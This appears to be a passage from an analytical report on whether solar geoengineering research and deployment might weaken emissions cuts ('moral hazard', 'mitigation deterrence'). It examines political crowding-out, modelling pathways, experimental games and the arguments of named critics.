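The other is how well cooling can substitute for emissions cuts, and how well people think it can. A planner who wrongly believed that cooling also prevented acidification would cut by 4 units instead of 5.33. Her error would raise the total by 2.7, to 28, which is still lower than with no cooling. A planner who ignored the cooling and kept cutting by 6.67 would also end up with a total of about 28. In this example, giving cooling no credit raises the total about as much as wrongly crediting it with preventing acidification. But the overconfident planner leaves more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which someone will have to deal with if the cooling stops.

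### The premises of a complete objection

Whichever of the four senses of moral hazard a critic has in mind, a complete objection on grounds of consequences or fairness needs five premises:

1. Talking about, researching or deploying cooling will lead particular people or governments to cut emissions less than they otherwise would.
2. Their cuts will fall below a baseline that the critic names and can defend.
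3. Falling below that baseline is a loss or a wrong, for a reason that the critic states.
4. The harm outweighs the good that the same activity does, including the warming that cooling would prevent and the mistakes that research would help governments to avoid.
5. Restricting the activity would prevent the harm at an acceptable cost, and would work better than milder measures.

Someone who objects to cooling as arrogant or greedy can leave out the fourth premise, and perhaps the first two, because the wrong would remain even if cooling didn't affect emissions. But the objection will persuade only people who share that moral view.

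The invented country's drop from 50% to 45% establishes only the first premise. If the ought baseline is right, the second holds too, since 45% is well below 60%. Clark's argument about later generations could supply the third. But a critic would still have to compare the extra emissions with the heat deaths and crop failures that cooling might prevent, and nobody yet knows enough about cooling to do that.

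Morrow admits that this is hard to judge in advance. Researchers can describe how governments might choose a worse mix of policies, without knowing whether they actually would. He concludes that researchers should take precautions to make such a choice less likely. Those precautions fall far short of stopping the research, and a critic who wants to stop it also needs the fifth premise.

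## Political crowding-out and mitigation deterrence

Solar geoengineering can lead a government to cut emissions less by giving politicians another way to say they are acting on climate change. This can happen even if nobody insures the government against climate damage, its citizens worry about the climate as much as ever, and no planner would advise smaller cuts. Suppose a parliament is about to pass a carbon tax by 52 votes to 48. Three of the 52 represent coal-mining districts and dislike the tax, but they have promised to act on climate change and have no other climate measure to vote for. An industry group then proposes a research programme on solar geoengineering, and the three decide that supporting it will keep their promise. They vote against the tax, which fails by 49 votes to 51.

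This is political crowding-out, because the prospect of one response has weakened the coalition behind another. Everyone can see how the three members voted, so there is no hidden action, and the members need not believe that cooling will work. If 70 members had backed the tax, losing three would not have changed the outcome. Wagner, in *Geoengineering*, calls effects of this kind "mitigation deterrence" or, in the worst cases, "mitigation obstruction".

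### Cooling as an argument against regulation

In the most familiar mechanism, people who already oppose climate regulation hear about solar geoengineering and present it as a cheaper alternative. Undecided lawmakers then have a reason, or an excuse, to weaken or delay a climate law.

People do make this argument. In 2008, while Congress was fighting over comprehensive climate legislation, Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, promoted geoengineering in an article. The Christian Science Monitor's *Using geo-engineering to combat global warming* quotes him as saying that it could address global warming "for just a few billion dollars a year". An opinion piece in The New York Sun claimed that successful geoengineering would "largely eliminate the regulatory burden" of checking that everyone complied with emissions limits, though it also said there was merit in combining the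 two. *Geoengineering and the Four Climate Change Truths*, on the website of the Thomas Jefferson Institute, a think tank, describes a talk that the institute's David Schnare gave that November. He discussed geoengineering as a way to break political roadblocks, and accused activists of using climate change to force centralised government policies on the country.

Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, made a similar argument at a hearing nine years later. He called for technology and innovation to lead the way, instead of "unworkable and costly government mandates" (Smith 2017, *Statement from Chairman Lamar Smith*). He also said that nobody yet knew enough about geoengineering to judge it. AIP, which covers American science policy, reported that most of those present urged caution.

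None of this shows that a lawmaker changed a vote. Wagner finds the concern well founded and cites Gingrich's article in support, then concedes that "that's exactly what Gingrich would say". The climate legislation of 2008 did fail, but an opponent who adds cooling to his arguments has not reduced support for it. Crowding-out requires the argument to win over someone who would otherwise have supported the law, like the three members from the coal districts.

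### Competition for money and attention

Cooling could also take money from emissions cuts if a government funds both from a fixed climate budget. The opinion piece in The New York Sun complained that geoengineering research received little federal money while the government committed hundreds of millions of dollars to alternative energy. Such complaints might lead a government to move money from alternative energy to geoengineering, but the piece is not evidence that this has happened.

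Whether Britain's two solar geoengineering programmes, worth £67 million together, have displaced any emissions cuts depends on what the money would otherwise have funded. Both funders support research, so it would most likely have gone to another research project. That project might have been about batteries, in which case the programmes displaced some work on emissions cuts, or about something unrelated to the climate.

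Attention is harder to measure. Wagner imagines environmentalists who finally have some momentum behind a policy they need and can't see why anyone would distract from it by talking about geoengineering. Al Gore, then US vice-president, was among those who raised the same objection to adaptation in the mid-1990s. Nobody knows how fast countries would have cut emissions if they had never discussed adaptation.

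The amount of attention politicians give to climate change isn't fixed. A committee that holds a hearing on solar geoengineering may drop one on power station emissions, or it may drop one on an unrelated subject, such as space telescopes, and spend more time on climate than it had planned.

### Future technology in today's plans

The best-documented mechanism so far involves carbon removal rather than solar geoengineering. Modellers whose work informs the IPCC look for emissions pathways that keep warming below a limit. As governments failed to cut emissions fast enough, the modellers added more carbon removal to the later years of these pathways, mostly from growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. For each tonne removed later in the century, a pathway can include one tonne less of emissions cuts now and still stay within the same limit.

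In *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies*, Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018) argue that the prospect of these technologies helped governments keep believing they could meet their targets through an orderly transition, without abrupt changes to the economy. They see a prima facie case that it has already helped to sustain inadequate agreements on emissions. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest, as when a modeller works out what it would take to meet a target and a minister concludes that the target is still within reach.

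The pathways explicitly include carbon removals, but it is less clear what governments would have done without them. They might have agreed to faster emissions cuts if modellers had told them the target was otherwise out of reach, or they might have abandoned the target.

Laws can also let carbon removal replace emissions cuts. Markusson and McLaren point out that Britain's legal target of net-zero emissions by 2050 depends on carbon removal as well as faster cuts. Suppose a law caps companies' emissions at 100 million tonnes but lets them emit more if they buy an equal amount of removal on a carbon market. If they buy 10 million tonnes of removal, they can emit 110 million tonnes. The net total is still 100 million, so the removal has replaced emissions cuts tonne for tonne. It would reduce the net total only if the government also lowered the cap. If the removal came from planting a forest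 that later burned down, net emissions would exceed the cap.

Cooling could not enter a net-zero target in this way, because such targets count greenhouse gases and the particles don't remove any. It could, however, count towards a temperature target. If modellers published pathways that kept warming to 1.5°C with the help of cooling from 2050, a government could adopt one and truthfully say that its plan met the goal. For carbon removal, Jebari and colleagues endorse setting separate targets for removal and emissions cuts, so that neither can replace the other. A government could similarly commit to an emissions target that no amount of cooling would relax.

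### Expecting others to relax

Many governments will cut emissions only if they think others will too. If one of them expects its neighbours to cut less because of solar geoengineering, it may cut less first, which gives the neighbours a reason to do the same. Similarly, within a country, a minister may drop a carbon tax because she wrongly believes that voters no longer want it.

The evidence on this comes from games. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) describes one in which each group of four had to contribute 120 tokens to prevent a disaster that would probably wipe out their money. Players could give 20 tokens directly, gamble them for an even chance of adding 40 or nothing, or keep them. In some groups, a randomly chosen leader moved first. When the leader kept the tokens, 29% of the other players did too, compared with 12% when the leader contributed. So one player's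 refusal led some others to refuse, but most still contributed, even though the group could then reach 120 tokens only if all three gambled and won, a chance of one in eight. These players had also seen the leader refuse, whereas a government often has to guess whether others will refuse.

Andrews, Delton and Kline tested guesses in a different game, first published in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022). They recruited people online and put them in groups of four "citizens" and one "policymaker". Each citizen had 100 tokens, worth a cent apiece, and was certain to lose them in a disaster unless the group contributed 160, an average of 40 per citizen. The policymaker had 60 tokens at stake but could not contribute, and decided only whether to use geoengineering. Geoengineering cost nothing, prevented the disaster completely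 if it worked, and left the group no worse off if it failed.

The computer set the chance of success at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and only the policymaker knew which. The citizens knew the five possible values and whether she had used geoengineering before they decided how much to contribute.

The citizens contributed about the same amount whether or not the policymaker had used geoengineering. But many policymakers withheld it when it was unlikely to work: 99% used it when it had a 90% chance of success, but only 39% did when the chance was 10%. Andrews and colleagues call this "moral hazard anticipation", because the policymakers seem to have feared that citizens would rely on geoengineering and contribute too little.

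In a second experiment, the researchers told only half of the citizens the possible odds, in case not knowing them made the others too optimistic. They also added groups that never heard of geoengineering. Citizens contributed about 50 tokens in every version. They gave slightly less when the instructions mentioned geoengineering, but the researchers think this difference probably means little.

Even slight distrust of citizens can justify withholding geoengineering when it is unlikely to work. Suppose a policymaker thinks the citizens will reach 160 tokens 80% of the time. If her decision doesn't affect their behavior, using geoengineering with a 10% chance of success raises the group's chance of escaping the disaster from 80% to 82%. But if using it means they reach 160 tokens only 77% of the time, the group's chance falls to about 79%. At 90% odds she doesn't have this worry, because the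 group has at least a 90% chance of escaping even if the citizens give nothing. Some players may also have seen no point in using something that would probably fail. The 61% who withheld geoengineering at the lowest odds may therefore have expected citizens to relax only slightly, or not at all.

The game gives some support to the idea that leaders act on mistaken beliefs about the public. However, the players acting as policymakers held back cooling, while critics fear that real leaders will hold back emissions cuts. These players were members of the public playing for less than a dollar. Andrews and colleagues cite research in which American officials played similar games much as other people do, but real officials also deal with lobbyists and elections, which the game left out.

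### Obstruction and accident

Deliberate obstruction means promoting or invoking solar geoengineering in order to weaken emissions cuts. It differs from the modellers' case, in which cuts may weaken although nobody intended it. An attempt at obstruction can also fail, if lawmakers ignore the lobbying. Intent matters for both blame and remedies. Making companies disclose their lobbying might expose an obstructive campaign, but it would not address modellers' good-faith but excessive reliance on future technology.

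*New WorldChanging Post on Geoengineering*, a piece by an environmental writer circulated around the start of Barack Obama's presidency, accuses a "Carbon Lobby" of "scrambling to find new reasons for delay", with geoengineering among them. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, was holding conferences on geoengineering at about that time. But in its announcement of the first one, which Econlib (2008) reproduced, the institute said it expected Congress to pass climate legislation in 2009 and asked what could be done if emissions still fell too slowly. Taken at face value, the announcement treats geoengineering as a backup. The organisers may have had other motives, but their interest in geoengineering is not enough to prove it.

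What people do afterwards is better evidence of whether they are sincere. Someone who sincerely prefers cooling to regulation should still want it when no regulation is in prospect, and be willing to pay for the research. Gingrich's record is ambiguous. In 2008 he also made an advertisement with the Democratic Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, that called for action on global warming. Three years later, according to The Christian Science Monitor, he had backed away from the claim that humans were causing it. His reversal is consistent with having wanted cooling only as an argument against regulation, but also with courting Republican voters.

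Obstruction becomes harder if audiences distrust people with something to gain. In another of Andrews and colleagues' games, only the leader knew how much a flood defence would cost, and in some groups the leader could keep a quarter of any money raised beyond the true cost. When leaders claimed the highest possible cost, 20% of players in those groups believed them, compared with 32% in groups whose leaders had nothing to gain by lying. Even so, half the players in the groups whose leaders could profit paid their full share of the claimed cost. Distrust is also less of an obstacle to a lobbyist when lawmakers want an excuse, since they can use his argument without believing it.

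### Deterrence for any reason

Markusson and colleagues wanted a term to cover all of these mechanisms. They think it important to ask of any climate policy whether it might "for any reason" deter or delay desirable levels of emissions cuts. They define mitigation deterrence as "the prospect of reduced or delayed mitigation" resulting from introducing or considering another climate intervention. Because they define it as a prospect, not an outcome, people may still be able to act in time to prevent it.

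The definition is useful because critics can raise a concern without first identifying an insurer, a bias or anyone acting in bad faith. It covers intended and unintended effects, and it applies to adaptation, carbon removal and other ways of cutting emissions as well as to solar geoengineering. For example, a government deters mitigation if it waits for a new kind of reactor when it could be building wind farms.

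The definition's breadth also has drawbacks. It covers everything from a planner's sensible choice to an oil company's campaign, so a finding of mitigation deterrence doesn't establish that anything has gone wrong or what to do about it. Markusson and colleagues acknowledge that deterrence is "not inherently problematic", and whether it does harm depends partly on the baseline. The definition also requires only that deterrence be possible, so almost any climate technology will qualify.

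Markusson and colleagues mostly discuss the causes of mitigation deterrence. They think earlier writers focused too much on individual decision-makers who misjudge how well one technology can replace another. On that view, scientists can prevent harm by telling ministers that carbon removal should supplement emissions cuts. Markusson and colleagues doubt this will be enough, because ministers never receive neutral information. Experts judge the technologies against a goal they have already chosen. If that goal includes clean air, new jobs and a fair division of the effort between rich and poor countries, carbon removal looks like a much poorer substitute for emissions cuts.

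They then ask who profits from a technology, an approach they call "cultural political economy". Carbon removal suits oil and gas producers because it suggests that society can clean up without quickly changing how it produces energy. It may suit them best as a promise, which costs little and protects the value of what they already own. Correcting a minister's beliefs would not remove the producers' interest. They conclude that researchers may have to take sides, including by giving particular groups material support.

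This explains why a technology that barely exists could affect policy today, and why accurate briefings may fail to prevent that. But their explanation is hard to test, because they can attribute slower emissions cuts to the interests behind fossil fuels and faster cuts to other people's resistance. They present the paper as a theoretical viewpoint and leave the evidence for later work. They also expect critics to say they are moving the goalposts from climate policy to capitalism, and they defend doing so because they think powerful interests put the goalposts where they are now.

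### Judging whole packages

Jebari and colleagues welcome the broader term but think it keeps the main fault of "moral hazard" by presenting cooling and emissions cuts as alternatives. They argue that governments, unlike insurers, can counter any slackening with other policies. They also suspect that if experts keep warning that politicians might use cooling in place of emissions cuts, politicians and the public will learn to think of it that way. They call the moral hazard framing "itself a moral hazard".

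Jebari and colleagues offer no direct evidence for this. The way cooling is described plausibly matters, since people in one study supported emissions cuts less after reading that cooling was a "great solution". But reading a warning about cooling is different from reading an advertisement for it. If critics stopped mentioning substitution, people who oppose regulation would probably go on proposing it. Jebari and colleagues would rather describe cooling as a way to buy time for emissions cuts, but this description suggests to governments that they have more time.

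Their alternative, "risk-response feedback", compares whole packages of policies. For each package, researchers estimate the sum of its direct effect on the climate and its indirect effect through people's behaviour. In one of their examples, a sea wall may make people more willing to emit because they feel protected, or it may remind them every day that the sea is rising. Researchers would weigh these two effects, consider whether another policy could improve the balance, and compare different ways of combining the wall with other measures.

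The approach is clearly better than asking only whether cooling deters emissions cuts. In the earlier example, a country cut its emissions by 45% instead of 50% because of cooling. A critic would count the five lost percentage points against cooling. Jebari and colleagues would ask whether a clean-electricity law could restore them, and would judge the research and the law together.

But parliament may pass the research budget and reject the electricity law. Companies that gain from delay will also lobby against the law, and lawmakers who wanted an excuse to delay will not try to offset the effect of having one. Markusson and colleagues had already argued that such interests shape climate policy. Jebari and colleagues write that the world will almost certainly need carbon removal as well as strong emissions cuts. But governments often fail to do what is necessary, which is one of the main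 reasons anyone is considering solar geoengineering.

Risk-response feedback can account for this objection if researchers treat the adoption of a counter-policy as another uncertain response. If the electricity law has a 40% chance of passing, the package will on average produce cuts of 47%, not the promised 50%. A government could improve those odds by holding the vote on the law before it funds the cooling programme, or by putting both measures in a single bill. Once the programme is funded, its supporters have less reason to vote for the rest of the package.

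### What would show that crowding-out had happened

Nobody can observe how much a country would have cut emissions if its politicians had never heard of solar geoengineering. Slow progress on its own is weak evidence of crowding-out, because emissions cuts were falling short long before many politicians had heard of the idea. Faster cuts would not rule out crowding-out either, since they might have been faster still without the idea.

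The most direct evidence would come from records of how a particular policy decision was made. A researcher could look for a lawmaker who dropped support for a carbon tax, or a ministry that weakened its emissions target between drafts. Private messages in which the lawmaker or officials gave solar geoengineering as the reason would be much stronger evidence than a speech, because politicians often say in public whatever sounds best. The researcher would also have to rule out other causes, such as a recession or a large donation, and show that the vote or the draft affected the final policy.

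Comparing countries could help to measure crowding-out. Suppose a country starts a cooling programme and then raises its planned emissions cut from 40% to 44%, while similar countries without a programme go from 40% to 50%. Crowding-out might explain the six-point gap. But a government may also fund cooling because it already expects to miss its targets, and then the programme would not be the cause of the gap. News of the research would also reach the other countries, and if their politicians planned smaller cuts in response, the comparison would understate the effect. Few countries have programmes, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

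When a plan includes a technology, modellers can run the same pathway with and without it to see how much smaller the early emissions cuts are when it is included. The difference measures how far the technology replaces early cuts in the modelled pathway. Finding out whether a government relied on that pathway would still require records of negotiations or cabinet discussions.

Wagner and Merk call the crowding-out of emissions cuts "clearly real", but they don't consider it a reason to avoid research. The speeches and articles show that people use cooling as an argument against regulation, but not whether the argument has reduced emissions cuts, or by how much. Governments could make this easier to find out by publishing their planned emissions cuts before they fund research, and then explaining any later changes.

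## What critics of solar geoengineering research claim

Opponents of solar geoengineering research often cite "moral hazard" without saying which kind they mean, but their wording usually suggests which. On its website, the campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement quotes a signatory who calls solar geoengineering "an unnecessary moral hazard, diverting resources and intellect from safer means of mitigation".

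A statement like this can be classified by what triggers the loss of emissions cuts (discussion, research or deployment), who responds, how their response weakens the cuts, and what baseline the critic has in mind. The trigger here is presumably research, since nobody is yet cooling the planet and discussion uses few resources. Funders and scientists respond by moving money and effort into that research, and the baseline is the work they would otherwise have done on cutting emissions.

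The signatory's statement describes competition for resources, a form of political crowding-out, so the evidence for it would come from research budgets rather than opinion polls. The signatory doesn't mention an insurer, or anyone who feels safer and takes more risks. The statement could be true even if everyone involved expected cooling to fail.

Budgets so far give little support to the claim that solar geoengineering research diverts money from research on emissions cuts. Erbach reports an estimate that solar geoengineering receives less than 0.1% of all funding for climate research, so the loss would be small even if all of that money had come from research on emissions cuts. It could become large if governments started paying for deployment, which might cost tens of billions of dollars a year. The diversion of researchers is harder to measure. A young engineer working on solar geoengineering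 might otherwise have designed heat pumps, though an atmospheric chemist who models sulphate particles probably would not have.

### What the critics say

The campaign's open letter, *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, draws on an academic article that the campaign dates to January 2022. The letter gives three reasons to stop developing the technology, and only one concerns emissions cuts. The other two are that nobody can ever fully know the risks and that no international institution could control deployment fairly.

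On emissions, the signatories fear that "speculative hopes" of future cooling will threaten existing commitments and discourage governments, businesses and societies from doing "their utmost" to decarbonise. They also expect industry lobbyists, climate denialists and some governments to use that possibility to argue for delay, which is clearly political crowding-out. The discouragement they fear could come from a complacent public or from a finance minister's careful calculation.

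"Commitments" and "utmost" are also different baselines. A country that promised to cut its emissions by 50% and cut them by 55% has kept its commitment, but if it could have cut them by 65%, it has not done its utmost.

The letter asks governments to deny public money for developing the technology, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents, and not deploy anything that others develop. It also asks them to object when international bodies treat cooling as a policy option, including in IPCC assessments. If the problem is false hope, these measures would only partly address it. They would make cooling look less official, but a critical IPCC assessment might reduce hopes more than silence would. The letter also does not call for a ban on private investment. According to Erbach, investors put $60 million into Stardust Solutions in October 2025 to develop reflective particles and a way to deliver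 them.

Opponents of one experiment have used the same argument. In 2021, Harvard researchers wanted to release a tiny quantity of particles over northern Sweden to study their effect on the chemistry of the stratosphere. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and environmental groups objected. The Institute of Development Studies' *Scientists call for international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering* lists the loss of commitment to emissions cuts among their reasons. The researchers postponed the experiment and later cancelled it.

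Marie Cavitte makes a fuller case on the campaign's website, in *We know enough to categorize Stratospheric Aerosol Injections (SAI) as a dangerous distraction*. She writes on behalf of 42 experts who published an assessment of polar geoengineering in September 2025, and uses "moral hazard" for several processes. People may become complacent because they hear that cooling is a quick fix. Powerful institutions may promote cooling to slow changes that threaten their money and influence, which she calls "predatory delay". She also thinks research funding makes cooling more credible to journalists, and through them to politicians. Complacency is close to risk compensation, whereas predatory delay and added credibility are forms of political crowding-out.

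Cavitte also wants limited resources to go to clean technology. But she reports that shrinking science budgets put researchers under pressure to accept geoengineering money for what is really basic climate research. In those cases, money meant for geoengineering supports other climate science, the reverse of what the signatory fears.

Cavitte is unusually hopeful about what emissions cuts will achieve. She gives current policies a four in five chance of keeping warming below 2°C, while Erbach reports that countries' latest plans would lead to 2.4°C even if carried out in full. If she is right, cooling would prevent less harm, so there would be less benefit to weigh against any loss of emissions cuts.

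The philosopher Wouter Peeters objects more to relying on cooling, carbon removal and adaptation than to studying them. In *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, Peeters (2025) describes moral hazard as a "structural process" in which these alternatives are politically more attractive than emissions cuts because they leave fossil-fuel interests and high consumption largely alone. In *Why cutting emissions still matters more than ever*, Peeters says the danger is not that people become lazy. Peeters also accepts, in a policy brief, that accurate information about the alternatives does not reduce public support for emissions cuts.

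He expects a vicious circle in which relying on backup plans weakens emissions cuts, and weaker cuts create a need for more backup. The size of the effect depends on how much governments reduce their cuts for each unit of backup. Suppose a government plans 10 units of backup, gives up half a unit of cuts for each unit of backup, and covers each shortfall with more backup. It then adds 5 units, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and ends up with 20 units of backup and 10 fewer units of cuts. Backup would grow without limit only if the government gave up at least a full unit of cuts for each unit of backup.

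Peeters also thinks it is inconsistent to assume that emissions cuts will fail but the alternatives will succeed, because both face the same political obstacles. This is a good argument about carbon removal, which many countries would need to pay for. It is weaker for stratospheric particles, since the open letter itself warns that a few powerful countries could deploy them against the wishes of most others.

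Several official bodies have also taken positions, which Erbach summarises. In *Géo-ingénierie climatique* (2025), France's Académie des sciences opposes research on specific methods because it might normalise the idea of geoengineering and discourage effective emissions cuts. In an October 2025 resolution, the European Parliament asked EU governments and the European Commission to ensure that public money for research on cooling does not replace money for research on adaptation and emissions cuts.

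Other official critics give different reasons. The African environment ministers, who back a non-use agreement, cite environmental, ethical and geopolitical risks. An advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council says that solar geoengineering would violate the right to food and water. The German Environment Agency worries that research will make it seem normal, and this concern could be as much about deployment as about emissions.

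Three other critics object to research itself. Legal Planet's *Should There Be a 'Non-Use' Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?* (2023) argues that idealised computer modelling tends to assist "predatory delay and procrastination". The summary of *The case for delaying solar geoengineering research*, an essay on an online forum, calls research a moral hazard but does not explain who would cut emissions less, or why. In *Ethical Anxieties About Geoengineering*, Hamilton (2011) expects governments under pressure from industry to adopt an inferior policy that has been made to look superior, against the national interest.

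The table sets out ten of these statements, starting with the most recent; the last two are undated.

| Statement | Trigger | Who responds | How cuts weaken | Baseline | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavitte | Prospect of cooling; research funding | Public, politicians, powerful institutions | Complacency, excuses for delay, added credibility | Quick, deep cuts | Political crowding-out; risk compensation |
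| Peeters | Reliance on alternatives | Political and economic systems | Alternatives don't threaten established interests | Urgent, ambitious cuts | Political crowding-out |
| European Parliament, reported by Erbach | Publicly funded research | EU and national funders | Money moves | Funding for other climate research | Political crowding-out |
| Académie des sciences, reported by Erbach | Research on specific methods | Not stated | Cooling comes to seem normal | "Effective" cuts | Unclear |
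| Legal Planet | Idealised modelling and speculation | Not stated | Procrastination, predatory delay | Not stated | Political crowding-out |
| Open letter | Hopes of future cooling | Governments, businesses, societies, lobbyists | Weaker incentives, an argument for delay | Existing commitments; utmost effort | Political crowding-out; partly unclear |
| Saami Council and environmental groups, reported by the Institute of Development Studies | An outdoor experiment | As in the open letter | As in the open letter | As in the open letter | Political crowding-out; partly unclear |
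| Hamilton | Research | Governments, under pressure from industry | An inferior policy looks superior | The national interest | Political crowding-out |
| *The case for delaying solar geoengineering research* | Research | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |
| Signatory quoted by the campaign | Research, by implication | Funders and scientists | Money and effort move | Work they would otherwise have done | Political crowding-out |

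Political crowding-out is the most common meaning, appearing in eight of the ten statements. Only Cavitte clearly describes risk compensation as well. None of the critics relies on insurance moral hazard. Hamilton rejects the comparison with insurance because he thinks it wrongly applies an idea about private markets to public policy. He keeps the phrase "moral hazard" only because it draws attention to political incentives.

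None of the critics clearly relies on rational substitution either, though defenders of research sometimes respond as if they did. In a letter to Issues in Science and Technology, Joe Aldy argues that the moral hazard objection presumes that governments already make the best possible emissions cuts and would cut less if cooling made those cuts less valuable. Real policy falls far short of that, so he doubts that governments would adjust it so precisely. This is a fair answer to fears of rational substitution, but lobbyists could use solar geoengineering as an excuse for weaker cuts even when existing policy isn't optimal.

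These ten statements are not a random sample, so they cannot show what most critics think. Three come from a single campaign, and the Institute of Development Studies also used that campaign's letter to describe the Swedish protest. For three of the statements, this report relies on other people's summaries. Political crowding-out is also the broadest of the four senses, so a vague sentence about "delay" fits it more easily than the others. The sample does show that prominent critics can make their case without claiming that ordinary people will relax.

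### Hale's fifteen arguments

Many other objections are also called "moral hazard", and some have nothing to do with emissions. Hale lists fifteen, two of which have variants. The right-hand column of this table, which is not part of his list, shows how each objection relates to emissions cuts.

| Argument | What the critic fears | Does it concern emissions cuts? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Business as usual | People carry on burning fossil fuels | Yes |
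| 2. Perverse behaviours | People consume even more than before | Yes |
| 3. Counterfactual world | The world ends up worse than it would have been without cooling | Only if smaller cuts are what makes it worse |
| 4. "Nail world" | People use the technology because they have it | No |
| 5. Abdicated responsibility | People no longer answer for the harm they do | Only if they would have answered for it by cutting emissions |
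| 5a. Political noise | Politicians get a way to avoid other measures | Yes |
| 6. Free riding | One country relies on another to rescue it | Only if it also cuts less |
| 6a. Cheating | A country exempts itself from a shared rule | Only if the rule is about emissions |
| 7. Perverse profits | Companies profit from the problem and so encourage pollution | Yes |
| 8. Technical dependence | Cooling blocks other technical solutions | Only if it blocks clean energy |
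| 9. Hubris | People come to think they can control the climate | No |
| 10. Extravagance | People keep up wasteful lives | Only if the waste adds to emissions |
| 11. Attitude | People keep the wrong attitude toward nature | No |
| 12. Moral education | People avoid a process of moral growth | No |
| 13. Governance | Countries or entrepreneurs act without permission | No |
| 14. Regulatory capture | Industry takes control of the rules | No, unless it captures rules on emissions |
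| 15. Political strategy | Countries use cooling to threaten each other | No |

Only four of the seventeen entries, counting variants separately, directly concern emissions cuts. Six more concern them only if one adds a further premise. The other seven could be serious problems even if every country cut its emissions as planned. For example, a company that sold reflective particles might write the safety rules for its own product. Hale compares this to subsidies for corn-based biofuels, which are hard to remove once in place.

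Hale objects that the business-as-usual argument does not describe moral hazard. His working definition requires an insured person to *increase* her exposure to risk, and someone who carries on as before does not. The objection holds if the baseline is earlier conduct, but not if the baseline is a future in which emissions would otherwise have fallen.

Using one label for all these objections makes it easy to answer the wrong one. A survey showing that people still support a carbon tax may count against the perverse-behaviours argument, but it has no bearing on hubris or on countries threatening each other. A critic can also move between objections without noticing. Hamilton, for instance, mainly fears that governments will cut emissions less, but adds that cooling would be wrong if it let the companies and countries most to blame escape responsibility. This second objection is close to Hale's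 abdicated responsibility, and larger emissions cuts elsewhere would not answer it.

*Toward a Responsible Solar Geoengineering Research Program*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, lists five separate concerns that have held research back: moral hazard, uncertainty, a slippery slope towards deployment, interfering with nature, and whether anyone could govern cooling.

A critic can reject research without worrying that it will weaken emissions cuts. In *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, published in Breakthrough Journal, Ted Nordhaus says he used to support research but now doubts its wisdom. He thinks slow warming has so far done societies little harm and that they adapt well to it, whereas termination shock could be catastrophic. He expects politicians to deploy cooling in response to an exaggerated or invented emergency, which resembles Hale's "nail world" argument. Nordhaus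 even suggests that cooling would strengthen the case for deep emissions cuts, because of the danger if it stopped.

### What research would have to do

Many critics who fear the effect of cooling on emissions want to stop research, long before any cooling starts. Climate Home News' *Overshoot Commission calls for research into solar geoengineering* builds this step into the definition, describing moral hazard as the idea that *researching* such technologies undermines support for existing climate policies. For research to have this effect before deployment, at least four things must be true:

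1. The research makes cooling look more promising or respectable than talk about it already does.
2. Someone with influence over emissions relaxes as a result, or uses the research as an excuse.
3. That person acts before the research has shown what cooling can really do, or ignores what it shows.
4. No other policy makes up for the lost emissions cuts.

Cavitte supports the first of these with a plausible chain of events in which a scientist publishes a study, journalists report it as a step towards deployment, and politicians read the coverage. A funding announcement from a large national agency may have the same effect before the research has produced any results. But she does not measure this effect.

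In *Picking Our Poison*, Freiman (2022) considers the related worry that research will tend to overstate the benefits of geoengineering and understate its drawbacks. He finds this plausible but not decisive, because people who have invested in any response to climate change tend to do the same for theirs. He also expects widespread suspicion of geoengineering to limit this bias.

Hamilton supplies the best evidence for the second condition. He calls it "virtually certain" that research will reduce the incentive to cut emissions. He relies mainly on the history of carbon capture and storage, in which a coal plant traps its carbon dioxide and buries it. The Australian and US governments promoted the technology soon after the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement, which they refused to ratify. In Germany, Angela Merkel backed plans for dozens of new coal plants, expecting them to capture their emissions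 later. Supporters admitted that the technology would make no difference to global emissions before the 2030s. By late 2011, developers had cancelled or shelved major projects in Scotland, the Netherlands and Australia.

This history shows that politicians will cite a technology long before it works. It is less clear whether they would have cut emissions more without it. Governments that had already refused to ratify Kyoto may have needed no further excuse, and Germany might have built coal plants anyway. Carbon capture also had billions of dollars in public funding and let governments present new coal plants as clean. Solar geoengineering has had far less funding, and Hamilton noted in 2011 that governments and energy companies were keeping their distance for fear of looking irresponsible.

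Hamilton also considers an objection from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, that the prospects for strong emissions cuts are already so poor that a substitute could hardly make them worse. He replies that the prospects differ between countries. China and the European Union were making substantial efforts at the time, and support for a carbon tax in Australia's parliament was "on a knife-edge", so close that even a weak excuse could decide the vote.

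Research could also affect emissions indirectly, by making deployment more likely. Hamilton expects scientists and investors to form a lobby that exaggerates the benefits of cooling. Suppose research raises the chance of deployment from 20% to 30%, and deployment would make a country cut its emissions by 10 percentage points less. The research then reduces the country's expected cuts by 1 point. A critic who attributes all 10 points to research assumes that it raises the chance of deployment from 0% to 100%.

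### If cooling turns out to work badly

Hamilton mainly fears that governments will delay emissions cuts while they wait for research that ends in failure. They would then have lost years of cuts without getting any cooling from solar geoengineering. A supporter of research would reply that without it, false hopes for the technology might have lasted longer.

Whether research reduces emissions cuts overall depends on how strong hopes for cooling would have been without it, and on how long the research takes. Suppose the mere idea of cooling reduces a country's emissions cuts by half a percentage point a year, and would keep doing so for 30 years if nobody investigated it. The total loss would be 15 points. Now suppose a research programme doubles the yearly loss to 1 point, but shows after ten years that cooling works badly, which ends the loss. The total would then be 10 points, 5 fewer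 than without the research.

If the same programme took twenty years, the total loss would be 20 points, 5 more than without the research. Research would also do harm if hardly anyone had taken cooling seriously beforehand. Suppose the idea alone leads to a loss of only 0.1 points a year, or 3 over the 30 years, and research adds the same half a point a year as before. Ten years of research would then bring the loss to 6 points, twice as much as from the idea alone.

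Cavitte doubts that research could ever provide a satisfactory scientific basis for going ahead with solar geoengineering. She expects most of the research to rely on computers, because large field trials would themselves carry global risks. If she is right, people could keep hoping for solar geoengineering for as long as the research is funded.

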